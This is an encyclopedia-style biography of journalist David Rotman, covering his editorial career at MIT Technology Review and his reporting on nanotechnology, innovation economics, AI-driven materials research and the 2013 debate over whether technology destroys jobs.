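# David Rotman: his career and his economics journalism at MIT Technology Review

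## From the chemical trade press to MIT Technology Review

David Rotman is an American science and business journalist. He writes and advises as editor at large of *MIT Technology Review*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's magazine about emerging technologies, and he helped run it as editor from 2005 to 2018. In debates about AI and employment, he is known chiefly for a 2013 article on whether technology destroys jobs, and he has since written often about how economists expect AI to change work and growth. He came to these questions from chemistry, and his first beat at the magazine was nanotechnology, the attempt to build useful structures only slightly larger than atoms.

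Rotman has a bachelor of science degree from the University of Massachusetts Amherst; his staff biographies do not give his field of study. Before 1998 he worked in New York City as managing senior editor of *Chemical Week*, a trade magazine for the chemical industry. He supervised its coverage of technology, research and environmental issues, according to an older version of his MIT Technology Review staff biography, *David Rotman*.

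### The relaunch of the magazine

*Technology Review*, as the magazine was then called, was replacing almost all of its staff when it hired Rotman. It dates from 1899, and MIT's alumni association published it for most of its first century. By the mid-1990s it had a good reputation but was losing about $200,000 a year, according to MIT News, in the university's own account of the relaunch. In 1996 the association appointed the magazine's first full-time publisher, Bruce Journey, who had sold advertising for *Fortune*. John Benditt, a former features editor of the journal *Science*, became editor in chief in September 1997.

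Benditt said in a statement in ScienceWriters' *Benditt, Named Editor Of 'Technology Review,' Describes New Format* that he wanted a magazine about how innovation happens, where it moves fastest, and what it does to culture and society. He also promised to cover mature industries such as transportation, and the kinds of companies, universities and government bodies that encourage new ideas.

In November 1997 the management cut two jobs and told nearly everyone else on the editorial staff to reapply for their own, competing with outsiders who answered advertisements in the *Boston Globe* and the *New York Times*. ScienceWriters' *'Technology Review' Has Major Shakeup, Gets Mixed Notices* reported that science writers on their profession's mailing list were almost uniformly hostile. Benditt answered that the alumni association had seen only two options, drastic change or the end of the magazine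 as a national publication. Nancy Cahners, a senior designer, gave him some support even though the layoffs directly affected her. She wrote to the *Globe* that a new staff would let Benditt change the magazine's focus without first talking people out of their established notions.

Rotman was one of the outsiders. Benditt later described the hiring in *Nanotech Gets Real*, an editor's column in MIT Technology Review from 2001 or 2002. Most of the candidates had not impressed him, but one application, written in a "dry, understated style", showed a good knowledge of chemistry and materials science, which he already planned to put near the center of the magazine. He invited Rotman up from New York for lunch at a chili restaurant in Brookline and asked for a list of story ideas. The list arrived a couple of days later and convinced Benditt to hire him. Rotman started in January 1998 as a senior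 editor covering nanotechnology.

The first issue under the new plan came out that April, with the slogan "MIT's Magazine of Innovation". The magazine had concentrated on science and technology policy, and would now cover corporate thinking, research and technical advances. It began with 92,000 subscribers and aimed for a circulation of about 200,000 by the end of 1999. The cover story, by the MIT professor Richard Lester, was about economic growth, which became Rotman's subject some years later. MIT News described the story as a call for the United States to regain its "productive edge" and raise living standards for all families, not just the top 40 percent.

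MIT still owns the magazine through a nonprofit company, Technology Review, Inc., which has its own board of directors. The masthead carries a notice that MIT does not always share the views the magazine publishes. MIT's ownership is relevant to Rotman's later work because several of the economists he has relied on most taught at MIT when he interviewed them.

### Early articles on nanotechnology

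In his early pieces on nanotechnology, Rotman tried to separate the field's laboratory results from the large popular literature of speculation about it in the late 1990s. For *Nanotech* (1998), he interviewed George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who had developed some of the field's main construction techniques. Whitesides gave data storage as a good example of what the work might lead to. Researchers had made disks with pits 50 nanometers (billionths of a meter) across, small enough to fit the contents of perhaps 1,000 compact discs into something the size of a wristwatch. But these were prototypes, and nobody knew how to make them in bulk. Whitesides said that until somebody did, nobody could know what the technology would be like.

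Much of the interview is about money. Whitesides put the cost of the next generation of chip factories at $3 billion to $10 billion each. An investor who wants a 20 percent return on $10 billion needs to earn $2 billion a year, and the factory remains state of the art for only a few years. Rotman also asked about the tiny machines that enthusiasts expected to swim through the bloodstream. Whitesides saw no way to build them, because of problems with power, friction and manufacturing. On power, heDescribed living cells as the natural examples of small self-powered systems, and even a bacterium is one to three micrometers (millionths of a meter) across, far above the nanoscale. Viruses are much smaller but have no power supply. He expected that in five or ten years people would be talking less about nanotechnology than about cheap electronics at the micrometer scale, in shoes, windows and grocery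 labels.

Rotman followed this with a long feature in MIT Technology Review, *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999). It opens with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Rice University, who believed that controlling materials down to the last atom would bring better batteries, stronger materials and cheaper electronics. Rotman then explains why chemists had begun to take such hopes seriously. In the early 1980s, physicists at IBM in Zurich invented the scanning tunneling microscope, which makes images of single atoms and can also move them. With this and related tools, researchers had built an abacus whose beads were single molecules, and IBM scientists had made a working transistor from one carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms a few nanometers wide.

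Rotman contrasted this work with the ideas of K. Eric Drexler, chairman of the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology. Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecule-sized robots that would position atoms mechanically, copy themselves, and in huge numbers make almost anything at almost no cost. Smalley objected on chemical grounds that where two molecules react, a dozen or so neighbors influence each atom, and a robot arm would have to control the motion of every one. Mark Reed, an electronics researcher at Yale, objected that no experiment had confirmed any of Drexler's ideas. Rotman also quoted a defender of assemblers, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox and a director of the Foresight Institute. Merkle argued that calculations and computer models showed assemblers to be possible, that self-replication was an old and sound idea in computer science, and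 that nothing in the scheme broke a physical law. Merkle's side conceded that developing assemblers would take decades.

Rotman sided with the experimenters. He wrote that few chemists, physicists or materials scientists saw any evidence that assemblers would work, and that their proponents had no clear plan for building them. The article does not prove that assemblers are impossible. Its last part turns to the more practical question Whitesides had raised of how to make nanoscale devices by the million. By one estimate, a tunneling microscope would need 1,000 years to build a single computer chip atom by atom. One group at IBM was trying to speed up the process by wiring more than 1,000 microscope tips to work in parallel. Other researchers hoped to use self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into the desired structure because it has the lowest energy, but so far they could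 make only the simplest structures this way. Rotman thought the solution to mass production might determine which devices became practical and how long they took to reach the market.

Benditt credited him with writing or editing nearly everything the magazine published on nanotechnology in the years that followed. Rotman's cover story "The Nanotube Computer", which Benditt summarized in his MIT Technology Review column, argued that the properties of carbon nanotubes suited them to replace the cathode-ray tubes then in most televisions and monitors. Benditt also expected nanotubes to change processors and memory. Samsung planned to sell nanotube screens as early as Christmas 2003, but liquid-crystal screens took over the market instead. Although Rotman was skeptical of hype, he could not easily have told which of several workable technologies would win on cost.

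### Editor and editor in chief

After Benditt, the writer Robert Buderi was editor in chief from 2002 to 2004, followed by Jason Pontin, formerly editor of the business magazine *Red Herring*. Rotman became editor in 2005, a narrower job than editor in chief. A conference biography from MIT Technology Review describes Pontin as responsible for editorial direction, media platforms and business strategy across the websites, print magazine, videos, newsletters and live events. Rotman, according to his staff biographies, supervised editorial work in print and online.

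The timing suggests that the magazine needed both because somebody had to look after the journalism from day to day while Pontin handled budgets and partnerships. In August 2005 he also took over as publisher, the head of the business side. MIT News' *Pontin named publisher of Technology Review* reported that the magazine was at the same time cutting its print schedule from 11 issues a year to six and moving resources to a website with daily commentary and news analysis.

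Digiday's *The Odd Role of the Publisher/Editor*, a profile of Pontin on a trade site for digital media, partly describes how this worked. Pontin attended most of the daily news meetings, but Rotman and the online editor, Will Knight, usually ran them. Pontin worked directly on all the long features, controlled the whole organization's budget, and spent much of his time traveling to look for business partners. So Rotman did not have the final say over the magazine's direction, and he shared the editing of even the major articles with Pontin, his superior.

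Pontin left in June 2017. The press release, MIT Technology Review's *Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau Takes on Role of CEO and Publisher* (2017), named a new chief executive and publisher but no new editor in chief. The magazine took five months to fill that post, and in the meantime Rotman, as editor, was presumably the senior journalist on the staff. Roush (2017), in *Quartz's Lichfield named editor of MIT Tech Review*, reported that the magazine had chosen Gideon Lichfield, a founding editor of the business news site Quartz, who started in early December. Lichfield was responsible for all editorial content and products but, unlike Pontin, was not also publisher.

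Rotman gave up the editorship in 2018 and became editor at large. Nobody seems to have taken over the title of editor. A staff list from about 2020 on the MIT Technology Review website lists Michael Reilly, an executive editor, directly below Lichfield, followed by Rotman. Mat Honan has been editor in chief since 2021. The masthead of the January/February 2026 issue, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), lists two executive editors directly below him, one for operations and one for the newsroom, and still lists Rotman as editor at large.

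### From chemistry to economics

MIT Technology Review has described Rotman's subjects in at least three ways. The older biography lists chemistry, biotechnology, materials science and environmental issues. On his author page, *David Rotman*, he writes that he is particularly interested in the intersection of chemistry, materials science, energy, manufacturing and economics. The version on the magazine's events site, also titled *David Rotman*, mentions only the economic and social impacts of emerging technologies.

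These descriptions don't reliably show when his interests changed. The older one is headed "Editor at Large", a post he took in 2018, but its text still calls him the editor and does not mention economics, although his article on jobs was by then five years old. His articles are better evidence. An archived MIT Technology Review list has ten that he published between October 2018 and March 2020, and six are plainly about economics. They cover unemployment, the year's best economics books, aging populations, a tax on robots, industrial policy for the climate, and the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that carbon emissions do. The other four cover computer chips, household robots, AI as a tool for invention, and the lack of diversity in DNA databases.

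Rotman still writes about laboratory science as well as economics. In 2025 he wrote about American tariffs, Chinese manufacturing, public spending on research, and the natural gas that AI data centers burn. His feature in the January/February 2026 issue of MIT Technology Review is about startups that use AI to speed up the discovery of new materials, a subject close to what Benditt hired him to cover.

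None of these biographies mentions a post outside the magazine since he joined it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society, has a page titled *David Rotman* that gives only his name, his affiliation and the paragraph from his author page. It doesn't explain why he is listed. He may have contributed to an event or a publication there, but nothing on the page indicates that he was elected a member or has held an office.

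### Productivity, automation and augmentation

Three terms recur throughout Rotman's writing on economics. *Productivity* is the economic value that people produce per unit of input, usually per hour of work. *Automation* means using a machine or software to do a task that a person used to do. *Augmentation* means using one to make a worker more capable, not to replace the worker. For example, software that enters a company's invoices into its accounts without a clerk automates the task, while software that points out likely errors as the clerk enters them augments the clerk. Either can raise productivity, but augmentation does not guarantee anyone's job. If each clerk can handle twice as many invoices, the company may keep half as many clerks, unless lower costs bring in enough new business to occupy them all.

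Economists argue over seemingly tiny differences in productivity growth because growth compounds. If output per hour grows at a yearly rate *g*, it doubles after *t* years, where (1 + *g*)^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Doubling takes about 47 years, roughly a working lifetime, at 1.5 percent a year and about 23 years at 3 percent. If an hour of work produces $50 of value today, in 47 years it would produce about $101 at the slower rate and about $201 at the faster rate, adjusted for inflation.

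## How innovation produces economic growth

Rotman seems to have moved from chemistry to economics by covering energy. By the late 2000s, companies were trying to turn the kind of materials research he covered into batteries, solar panels and biofuels. These products needed factories that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and private investors were often unwilling to pay for them without government help. To report on these factories, he had to ask what the public would get for its money.

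In the articles that followed, Rotman and the economists he interviewed repeatedly argued that new digital products have not been enough to make rich economies grow quickly. They also argued that public research and government policy strongly influence what people invent.

### Stimulus money and new technology

In *Can Technology Save the Economy?*, Rotman (2009) examined President Obama's stimulus bill, which devoted about $100 billion to technology, including some $60 billion for energy. He cited an estimate that innovation accounts for as much as 90 percent of new economic growth. Better technology lets people make more things more cheaply and can open new markets, both of which raise productivity. For example, the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson told him that information technology probably explained almost all of the productivity growth in the boom that began in 1995, although spending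 on it was only about 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP).

The bill's supporters hoped that energy technology would do the same, and would also create jobs immediately. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that lobbies for federal technology programs, defended the plan with an idea from John Maynard Keynes. Keynes had suggested that a government in a depression could bury bottles of money in old coal mines and let people dig them up, if it could think of nothing better. Atkinson wanted "solar-energy bottles", meaning spending that would put people to work now and leave something useful behind.

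Several of the economists Rotman interviewed thought the two aims conflicted. Robert Stavins of Harvard said that a stimulus has to be quick and labor intensive, whereas rebuilding the electricity grid takes years. Paul Romer, then at Stanford, worried that prominent failures would discredit the case for public support of innovation. Jorgenson objected to the subsidies themselves. He argued that a technology that has been around for years and still cannot survive without a subsidy has failed the market test, so there has to be some other reason to pay for it. Climate change was such a reason, but he thought a carbon tax would address it better because companies would find the cheapest ways to cut emissions themselves. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, also wanted a carbon tax, along with public money for basic research. He said government had helped computing by funding basic research, but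 it would have been "a kiss of death" if officials had tried to dictate how to wire the machines.

Some of the criticism was weaker than the rest. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Northwestern University, said that the bill's $7.2 billion for broadband would easily fall short. About 5.2 million households wanted broadband and could not get it, and the most optimistic estimate of the cost was $1,000 each. At that price, the money would cover 7.2 million households. It would fall short only if the average cost exceeded roughly $1,400, which is plausible for remote houses, though Greenstein acknowledged that nobody knew the real figure. There was also a case for the energy money apart from job creation. The banking crisis had cut off financing for renewable energy, and David Victor of Stanford pointed out that if the companies collapsed, the industry would take a long time to rebuild.

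Rotman's second article on the stimulus, "Chasing the Sun", was about a plan to build the country's largest urban solar plant in Chicago. In MIT Technology Review's *Letters and Comments* (2009), a reader complained that Rotman had considered only the up-front cost, and that a sound analysis would cover the plant's whole life. The difference matters for solar power because plants are expensive to build but need no fuel.

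### Factories and the ability to invent

Two years later Rotman made his own argument about manufacturing in *Can We Build Tomorrow's Breakthroughs?*, the opening article of a special issue of MIT Technology Review (2011). In the letter introducing the issue, the editor reported that American manufacturing jobs had fallen by six million, or 34 percent, between 2000 and 2010, and attributed much of the loss to production moving abroad, more than to automation. Rotman considered how this move would affect innovation. The American computer industry had outsourced much of its production and concentrated on design, but he doubted that companies in energy and advanced materials could do the same.

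One of the two researchers Rotman relied on, Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, used the term "industrial commons" for the shared research knowledge, engineering skill and manufacturing expertise behind a technology. A country that loses its industrial commons also tends to lose related technologies. For instance, as silicon chip production moved to Asia, developing new silicon solar cells in the United States became harder.

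Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University had studied integrated photonics, which puts lasers and modulators on one chip. After the telecom industry collapsed in the early 2000s, many manufacturers moved to East Asia to save money. Manufacturing practices there made the integrated chips uneconomic, so the companies largely stopped developing them. Fuchs's case is the more striking of the two because the technology did not simply move to another country.

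The obvious objection in 2011 was Solyndra, a solar company that had just gone bankrupt after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Critics took it as proof that governments are bad at picking winners. Rotman agreed that the government had backed some notorious failures, but he blamed Solyndra's collapse on poor manufacturing decisions. The company had counted on a radically new process being cheaper than a well-optimized old one, although new processes almost never are at first, and it had started planning a second factory before it finished expanding the first. This explains the bankruptcy well but only partly answers the critics, since an official who chooses companies has to foresee such mistakes. Rotman's example of success, the battery company A123 Systems, also filed for bankruptcy, in October 2012. A123 came out of MIT research, learned to manufacture in China and South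 Korea, and then built plants in Michigan with a $249 million federal grant.

### Pricing carbon and directing investment

In April 2019, Rotman returned to both of the 2009 remedies, a price on carbon and public investment, in two pieces published on the same day. The first, MIT Technology Review's *The one number you need to know about climate change*, explains the social cost of carbon, the total damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the world. A car emits about a ton on a drive from San Francisco to Chicago. Common estimates of the damage are $40 to $50, so charging the driver for it would add about 20 percent to the $225 spent on fuel. But the Trump administration had put the number at $1 to $7, and some academics put it at $400 or more.

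Part of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the future. Economists convert future damage into today's money with a discount rate *r*, so damage *D* in *t* years counts as *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t* now. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his climate models, has used a rate of about 4 percent, and the British economist Nicholas Stern used 1.4 percent in a 2006 report. At Nordhaus's rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $20 today. At Stern's rate it is worth about $249, so he would spend roughly 12 times as much to prevent it.

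The rest of the disagreement is about the damage itself, where Rotman reported progress. Older models divided the world into a dozen or so regions at most, while the Climate Impact Lab, a group of about 35 scientists, was using 24,000. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helps direct the lab, had found that deaths alone added $30 to the cost of each ton. Earlier mortality estimates came from seven wealthy cities, most of them fairly cool. Greenstone's colleague Solomon Hsiang calculated that each degree of warming would cut American GDP by about 1.2 percent, but that the worst-hit counties could lose around 20 percent, while parts of the north would gain.

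The Green New Deal was a set of proposals on climate and inequality from progressive members of Congress. Rotman thought its supporters were right that climate policy could not ignore inequality, but wrong to "paper over the financial sacrifices" it would demand in the near term. The benefits would take decades to exceed the costs, and a rise in fuel prices much smaller than his 20 percent figure had just caused riots in France.

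The companion piece, MIT Technology Review's *The economic argument behind the Green New Deal* (2019), is an interview with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. She favors industrial policy, in which a government steers investment, and has long argued that public funding was crucial to technologies from the internet to biotech. She said most economists think governments should only fix markets that fail. She wanted governments to help create markets by setting a goal, such as lower emissions, and then supporting many experiments across the economy. She also wanted this support to come with conditions, so that companies would reinvest their profits and spend less on buying back their own shares.

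Mazzucato agreed with the skeptics of 2009 that governments should not manage projects in detail or pick a couple of industries to subsidize. But she did not think correcting prices was ambitious enough, whereas Jorgenson would have set a carbon price and let the market choose the technologies. The interview is short, and Rotman did not press her on how officials would recognize a failed experiment and stop funding it.

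### Why research is yielding less

Rotman gave his fullest account of slow growth in *AI is reinventing the way we invent* (MIT Technology Review, 2019). Romer had won a Nobel Prize the year before for showing how investment in new ideas drives growth, and Rotman asked what would happen if ideas were becoming more expensive. He drew on a paper by Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, Michael Webb and John Van Reenen, economists then at Stanford and MIT. In their framework, the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth each researcher produces. Rotman mistakenly defined research productivity as the inverse, the number of researchers needed for a given result. US growth had not sped up as the number of researchers rose, so each researcher must have been contributing less.

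The economists estimated that research productivity was falling by 5.3 percent a year across the American economy, by around 5 percent in research on crop yields, and by 6.8 percent in computer chips. Doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. To offset a 5.3 percent annual decline and keep growth steady, a country has to increase its research effort at about the same rate, which doubles the effort every 13 years (ln 2 / 0.053 ≈ 13). Rotman's warning that research investment would have to double in 13 years "just to keep treading water" comes from this estimate.

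The economists may have chosen old fields where little remained to discover, but newer fields did not seem to be making up for them. If they had been, the whole economy should have grown faster. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern, thinks the great inventions, such as electric light and the internal-combustion engine, are behind us. Rotman preferred the explanation of Gordon's colleague Ben Jones, who calls the problem "the burden of knowledge". As science accumulates, each researcher needs longer to learn it and masters a smaller part. If Jones is right, big ideas are still there to find, but finding them takes larger and more expensive teams.

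Rotman noted that growth had been sluggish since the mid-2000s, through the years of smartphones and Facebook. Official statistics miss part of what these products are worth. An online map costs its user nothing, so GDP includes little beyond the advertising that pays for it. But statisticians have always missed part of the value of free services, including broadcast radio and television, so this could explain a slowdown only if the missing part grew much faster after the mid-2000s than before. The decline in research productivity also appears in physical measures, such as bushels per acre and transistors per chip, which do not depend on estimates of what a free app is worth.

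### The end of Moore's law

Rotman published "We're not prepared for the end of Moore's Law" in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. The industry planned around this forecast for decades, although it is not a law of nature. Over 50 years, doubling every two years produces about a 33-million-fold increase. Rotman credited Moore's Law with fueling the prosperity of those 50 years and wrote that its end was in sight.

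One of his sources was Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studies the economics of computing. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth explain why a slowdown in chip improvement could reinforce itself. Computing is a general purpose technology, one that changes many industries, and for decades better chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next generation. As improvement slows, users with demanding tasks have more reason to switch to specialized chips. This leaves fewer buyers to pay for progress in ordinary processors, and everyone who still depends on them falls behind. Rotman had already discussed the cost of chipmaking in 1998, when Whitesides talked to him about multibillion-dollar chip factories.

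How much growth depends on better chips is difficult to estimate. Thompson explained in MIT News' *Q&A* that economists usually measure computing by what companies spend on it. But this year's chip may cost the same as last year's and be much more powerful, which is hard to adjust for. The history is also ambiguous, since cheaper computing coincided with fast productivity growth in the late 1990s, but productivity growth slowed after the mid-2000s even as chips kept improving. Better chips were evidently not enough to keep growth high, though growth could still be lower if chips stopped improving.

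### The return on public research

Van Reenen did not find his results depressing, and he told Rotman that a country can keep up healthy productivity growth if it is willing to pay for more research. In the same 2019 article, Rotman wrote that most large companies had given up the kind of basic research once done at AT&T's Bell Labs, and that federal research spending had been flat, particularly outside the life sciences.

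In 2025, with federal research budgets under pressure, Rotman wrote an article on how to measure the returns on research spending. In its subtitle he told readers to forget "the glorious successes of past breakthroughs" and look at what the public gets for its money. Measuring returns is a better test than listing famous inventions, because such a list leaves out the projects that led nowhere.

According to a summary by Atkinson's think tank, ITIF (*CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity*, 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025) showed that federal research spending outside defense has a strong causal effect on productivity in private companies, with a social return of 140 to 210 percent. A social return includes the gains to everyone, including companies that build on research they did not pay for. These spillovers are the usual argument for public funding,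 because a company that cannot capture the full benefit of its research will do too little of it.

ITIF also warned that federal research spending fell by 60 percent as a share of GDP over the last three major rounds of deficit reduction. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that most of those cuts fell on defense research, while other research was largely spared or even gained funding. Cuts to nondefense research could therefore damage growth more than the earlier rounds did.

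A government cannot tell from a high average return which projects to fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* acknowledges that supporters of public research still cannot answer basic questions about who benefits, how soon, and compared with what alternative. Rotman was open about this, and *A Good Idea to Cut Public Funding for R&D?* (Mireles, 2025), a favorable notice on a law blog, mentions that Rotman's article leaves many questions open.

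### AI as a tool for discovery

If research is becoming more expensive, the alternative to spending more is to make it cheaper. In 2019 Rotman thought AI might do this. He took the idea from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, in which Cockburn, Henderson and Stern suggested that AI could be a new "method of invention". Much research consists of predicting which of many candidates will work. There may be 10^60 molecules that could serve as drugs, and chemists can test only a tiny fraction of them, but a program trained on known molecules can pick out those most worth making.

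Rotman was most interested in materials, where a new discovery took 15 to 20 years. Venture capitalists generally want their money back within seven years, so they had abandoned the field. Tonio Buonassisi, an engineer at MIT, hoped to cut the time to between two and five years. In Toronto, the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik was waiting for a $1.2 million robot. He planned for AI to propose a material, the robot to make it, instruments to test it, and AI to choose the next experiment. He expected to make 48 new materials every two days. Rotman also quoted Angel Guzman-Perez, a drug researcher at Amgen, who said many medicinal chemists were skeptical because they had seen several supposedly revolutionary technologies prove only somewhat helpful.

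Rotman returned to the subject in "The next materials", in the January/February 2026 issue of MIT Technology Review. The field had far more money by then, and four startups he profiled had raised $805 million between July and October 2025. But he reported no convincing big win, and wrote that after nearly 40 years of covering materials he could remember only a few commercial breakthroughs.

He now put more emphasis on the laboratory. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that AI had found "millions of new materials", including 380,000 especially stable crystals. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined some of them and found none that were truly novel. One problem was that DeepMind had simulated the crystals at absolute zero, where atoms stay in order. At ordinary temperatures the atoms move about, and some of the "new" crystals were ordered versions of disordered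 ones that chemists already knew. DeepMind has since had some success working with laboratories to make some of its predicted compounds.

A widely discussed paper by an MIT graduate student had reported that AI greatly increased the number of materials a company's scientists discovered. Economists lost this evidence in May 2025, when MIT said the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse (Clancy, 2025, *May 2025 Updates*). Acemoglu and another MIT economist, David Autor, said they had no confidence in its data.

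The startups in Rotman's 2026 article were building automated laboratories much like the one Aspuru-Guzik had planned, because making and testing a material still takes far more time and money than imagining one. Solid materials are especially awkward to automate because a robot has to mix and heat powders, whereas a drug laboratory mostly handles liquids. Gerbrand Ceder, who appeared in Rotman's 2011 article as an MIT scientist using computers to search for battery materials, was now chief science officer of Radical AI, one of the startups. He had run an automated laboratory at Berkeley that reported making 41 new materials, although critics questioned how new they were. Ceder told Rotman that "a lot of tool building" remained to be done.

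## Whether technology destroys jobs: the 2013 article and its critics

In June 2013 Rotman, who was then the magazine's editor, wrote *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (MIT Technology Review, 2013). He built it around the argument of two MIT researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson, a professor at the Sloan School of Management, and his coauthor Andrew McAfee, who believed that computers had been destroying jobs faster than they created them. The two had stopped assuming that higher productivity is good for workers, as most of the economists Rotman interviewed about growth did.

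The headline states their conclusion as fact, but the article is more cautious. Rotman gave a lot of space to three labor economists who doubted the argument, and he never wrote that he accepted it.

### The great decoupling

Brynjolfsson and McAfee had made much of their case in a 2011 book, *Race Against the Machine*. They began writing it to explain the economic benefits of digital technology, and Brynjolfsson had spent much of the 1990s looking for evidence that computers raised productivity. Their argument starts from a chart of American productivity and total employment, which rose together for decades after the Second World War. Businesses got more value from each worker, the country became richer, and the extra spending created more jobs.

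From 2000, productivity kept rising while employment stalled, and by 2011 there was a large gap between them, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the "great decoupling". In another of Brynjolfsson's charts, gross domestic product soars but median income does not. He blamed both problems on technology, which he said was advancing faster than workers could learn new skills and companies could reorganize.

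W. Brian Arthur, a former Stanford economist, suggested to Rotman how this could happen without many visible robots. In what he called the "autonomous economy", software deals directly with other software. When a customer orders a book online, for example, programs can charge the card, reserve a copy and arrange delivery without a clerk.

The charts are better evidence that jobs and incomes stalled than that technology was responsible. Output equals employment multiplied by output per worker, so employment growth roughly equals output growth minus productivity growth. If output and productivity both grow at 2 percent a year, employment does not grow. The arithmetic is the same whether machines are improving quickly or customers are spending too little. There is also no reason to expect productivity and employment to rise together forever, because productivity can rise indefinitely but employment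 cannot outgrow the working-age population for long.

### The labor economists' doubts

Richard Freeman of Harvard told Rotman that "no one really knows" why job growth had been so slow. Global trade and the financial crises of the early and late 2000s could also explain it, and economists find it very hard to separate their effects from those of technology. Freeman doubted that technology could change so many industries quickly enough to explain the slow growth. In 2011, Rotman's own magazine had attributed much of the loss of factory jobs to production moving abroad.

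David Autor of MIT agreed that something had changed in 2000, but he saw little evidence that computers were the cause. He also questioned whether productivity had grown strongly over the previous decade, since economists measure it in different ways. If it had not, there was no decoupling to explain, and jobs might have been scarce because the economy was weak.

Autor thought computers had changed which jobs people do. Since at least the 1980s, computers had taken over bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work, which typically paid middle-class wages. Well-paid work requiring creativity and problem solving had expanded, and so had low-paid work that is hard to automate, such as cleaning, restaurant work and home health care. Economists call this *job polarization*. If a town loses 100 bookkeeping jobs and gains 50 in software and 50 in home care, total employment is unchanged,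 but the bookkeepers may have to retrain for years or accept much lower pay.

Lawrence Katz, also of Harvard, based his doubts on history. Agriculture employed 41 percent of Americans in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Manufacturing's share fell from 30 percent after the Second World War to around 10 percent in 2013, partly because of automation. Katz had found no period in which such changes reduced the total number of jobs for long, although workers sometimes needed decades to learn the skills for new ones. He credited part of America's success in the early 1900s to the spread of secondary schooling as farm work disappeared. But he would not rule out a different outcome if digital technology proved disruptive enough.

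Rotman was more willing to accept Brynjolfsson and McAfee's claims about inequality. They argued that digital technology favors "superstars." For example, the creator of a tax-preparation program might earn millions or billions of dollars while many accountants lose work. Rotman noted that not everyone agreed with the pair, but he found it hard to ignore their warning that technology was widening the income gap.

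### Kiva, Baxter and Watson

Rotman visited companies that made new machines to see how the machines were affecting workers. Kiva Systems, which Amazon had bought for $775 million in 2012, built robots that carry racks of goods to the people who pack orders. Warehouses with the robots could handle up to four times as many orders as those without them, where workers might spend 70 percent of their time walking.

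Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, doubted that the robots had put many people out of work. He had worked at Webvan, an online grocer that failed after spending $120 to ship each $100 order, and he argued that cheaper handling allows such companies to survive and hire. This is plausible for a growing retailer. But a warehouse that needs only a quarter as much labor per order must handle more than four times as many orders before it employs more people than it would have without robots. Some of those orders also come from customers who used to go to shops, which may then cut jobs.

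Rodney Brooks, the founder of Rethink Robotics, gave a similar answer about Baxter, a fairly cheap robot for small factories. He compared it to an electric drill, which makes a construction worker more productive without taking the worker's job. Both men were selling robots, so they had an interest in saying this. Still, Rotman agreed that it was hard to see such machines replacing most factory workers soon, and acknowledged that large-scale displacement was not easy to find.

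Rotman expected more trouble in offices. IBM was testing Watson, the computer system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an adviser to doctors. He thought it was far from having a physician's judgment. But IBM was also about to sell Watson to call centers, where questions are usually simpler, and he could easily imagine it replacing many of the people who still worked there.

One prediction in the article has clearly failed. John Leonard, an MIT engineer, said that robots would not simply replace people on a massive scale in his lifetime, because they cope badly with the unexpected. "The semiautonomous taxi will still have a driver," he told Rotman. Four years later Waymo, Google's self-driving company, invited the public to join a trial in Phoenix, as Brookings' *Seeking a policy response to the robot takeover* (2017) mentioned. In 2020 it opened a service there with nobody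 at the wheel. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in several American and Chinese cities, and by early 2026 Waymo alone was selling more than 400,000 rides a week. Its staff can give the driverless cars remote advice when they have trouble.

### Atkinson's rebuttal

Robert Atkinson, the think-tank president who had defended the 2009 stimulus to Rotman, wrote a rebuttal. His organization, ITIF, introduced it by saying that Rotman's title "sums up the article's thesis". Atkinson held that technology has never destroyed jobs on balance and never will.

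In *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?*, a report ITIF published in September 2013, Miller and Atkinson accused people who blame machines for unemployment of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. They argued that if a company saves $1 million a year by automating, the money goes to its customers as lower prices, to its workers as higher wages, or to its owners as profit. Whoever gets it can spend or invest it, which creates work elsewhere. Miller and Atkinson thought this could continue because human wants are nearly infinite, and as evidence they cited how many people would love to win the lottery.

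They also pointed out that fear of automation tends to follow recessions. John F. Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the 1960s. By 1966 unemployment was very low, and a national commission concluded that technology did not threaten employment.

This criticism applies mostly to the headline of Rotman's article. Katz makes the historical argument in the article itself, and Rotman wrote that employment had always recovered from such shocks before. Even the note headed "Why it matters" in Rotman (2013) says only that economic theory and government policy would need rethinking "if technology is indeed" destroying jobs. Atkinson could fairly complain that the title asserted what the text left open. Many more people see a headline than read the 3,000 words under it, and Rotman was the magazine's editor as well as the article's author.

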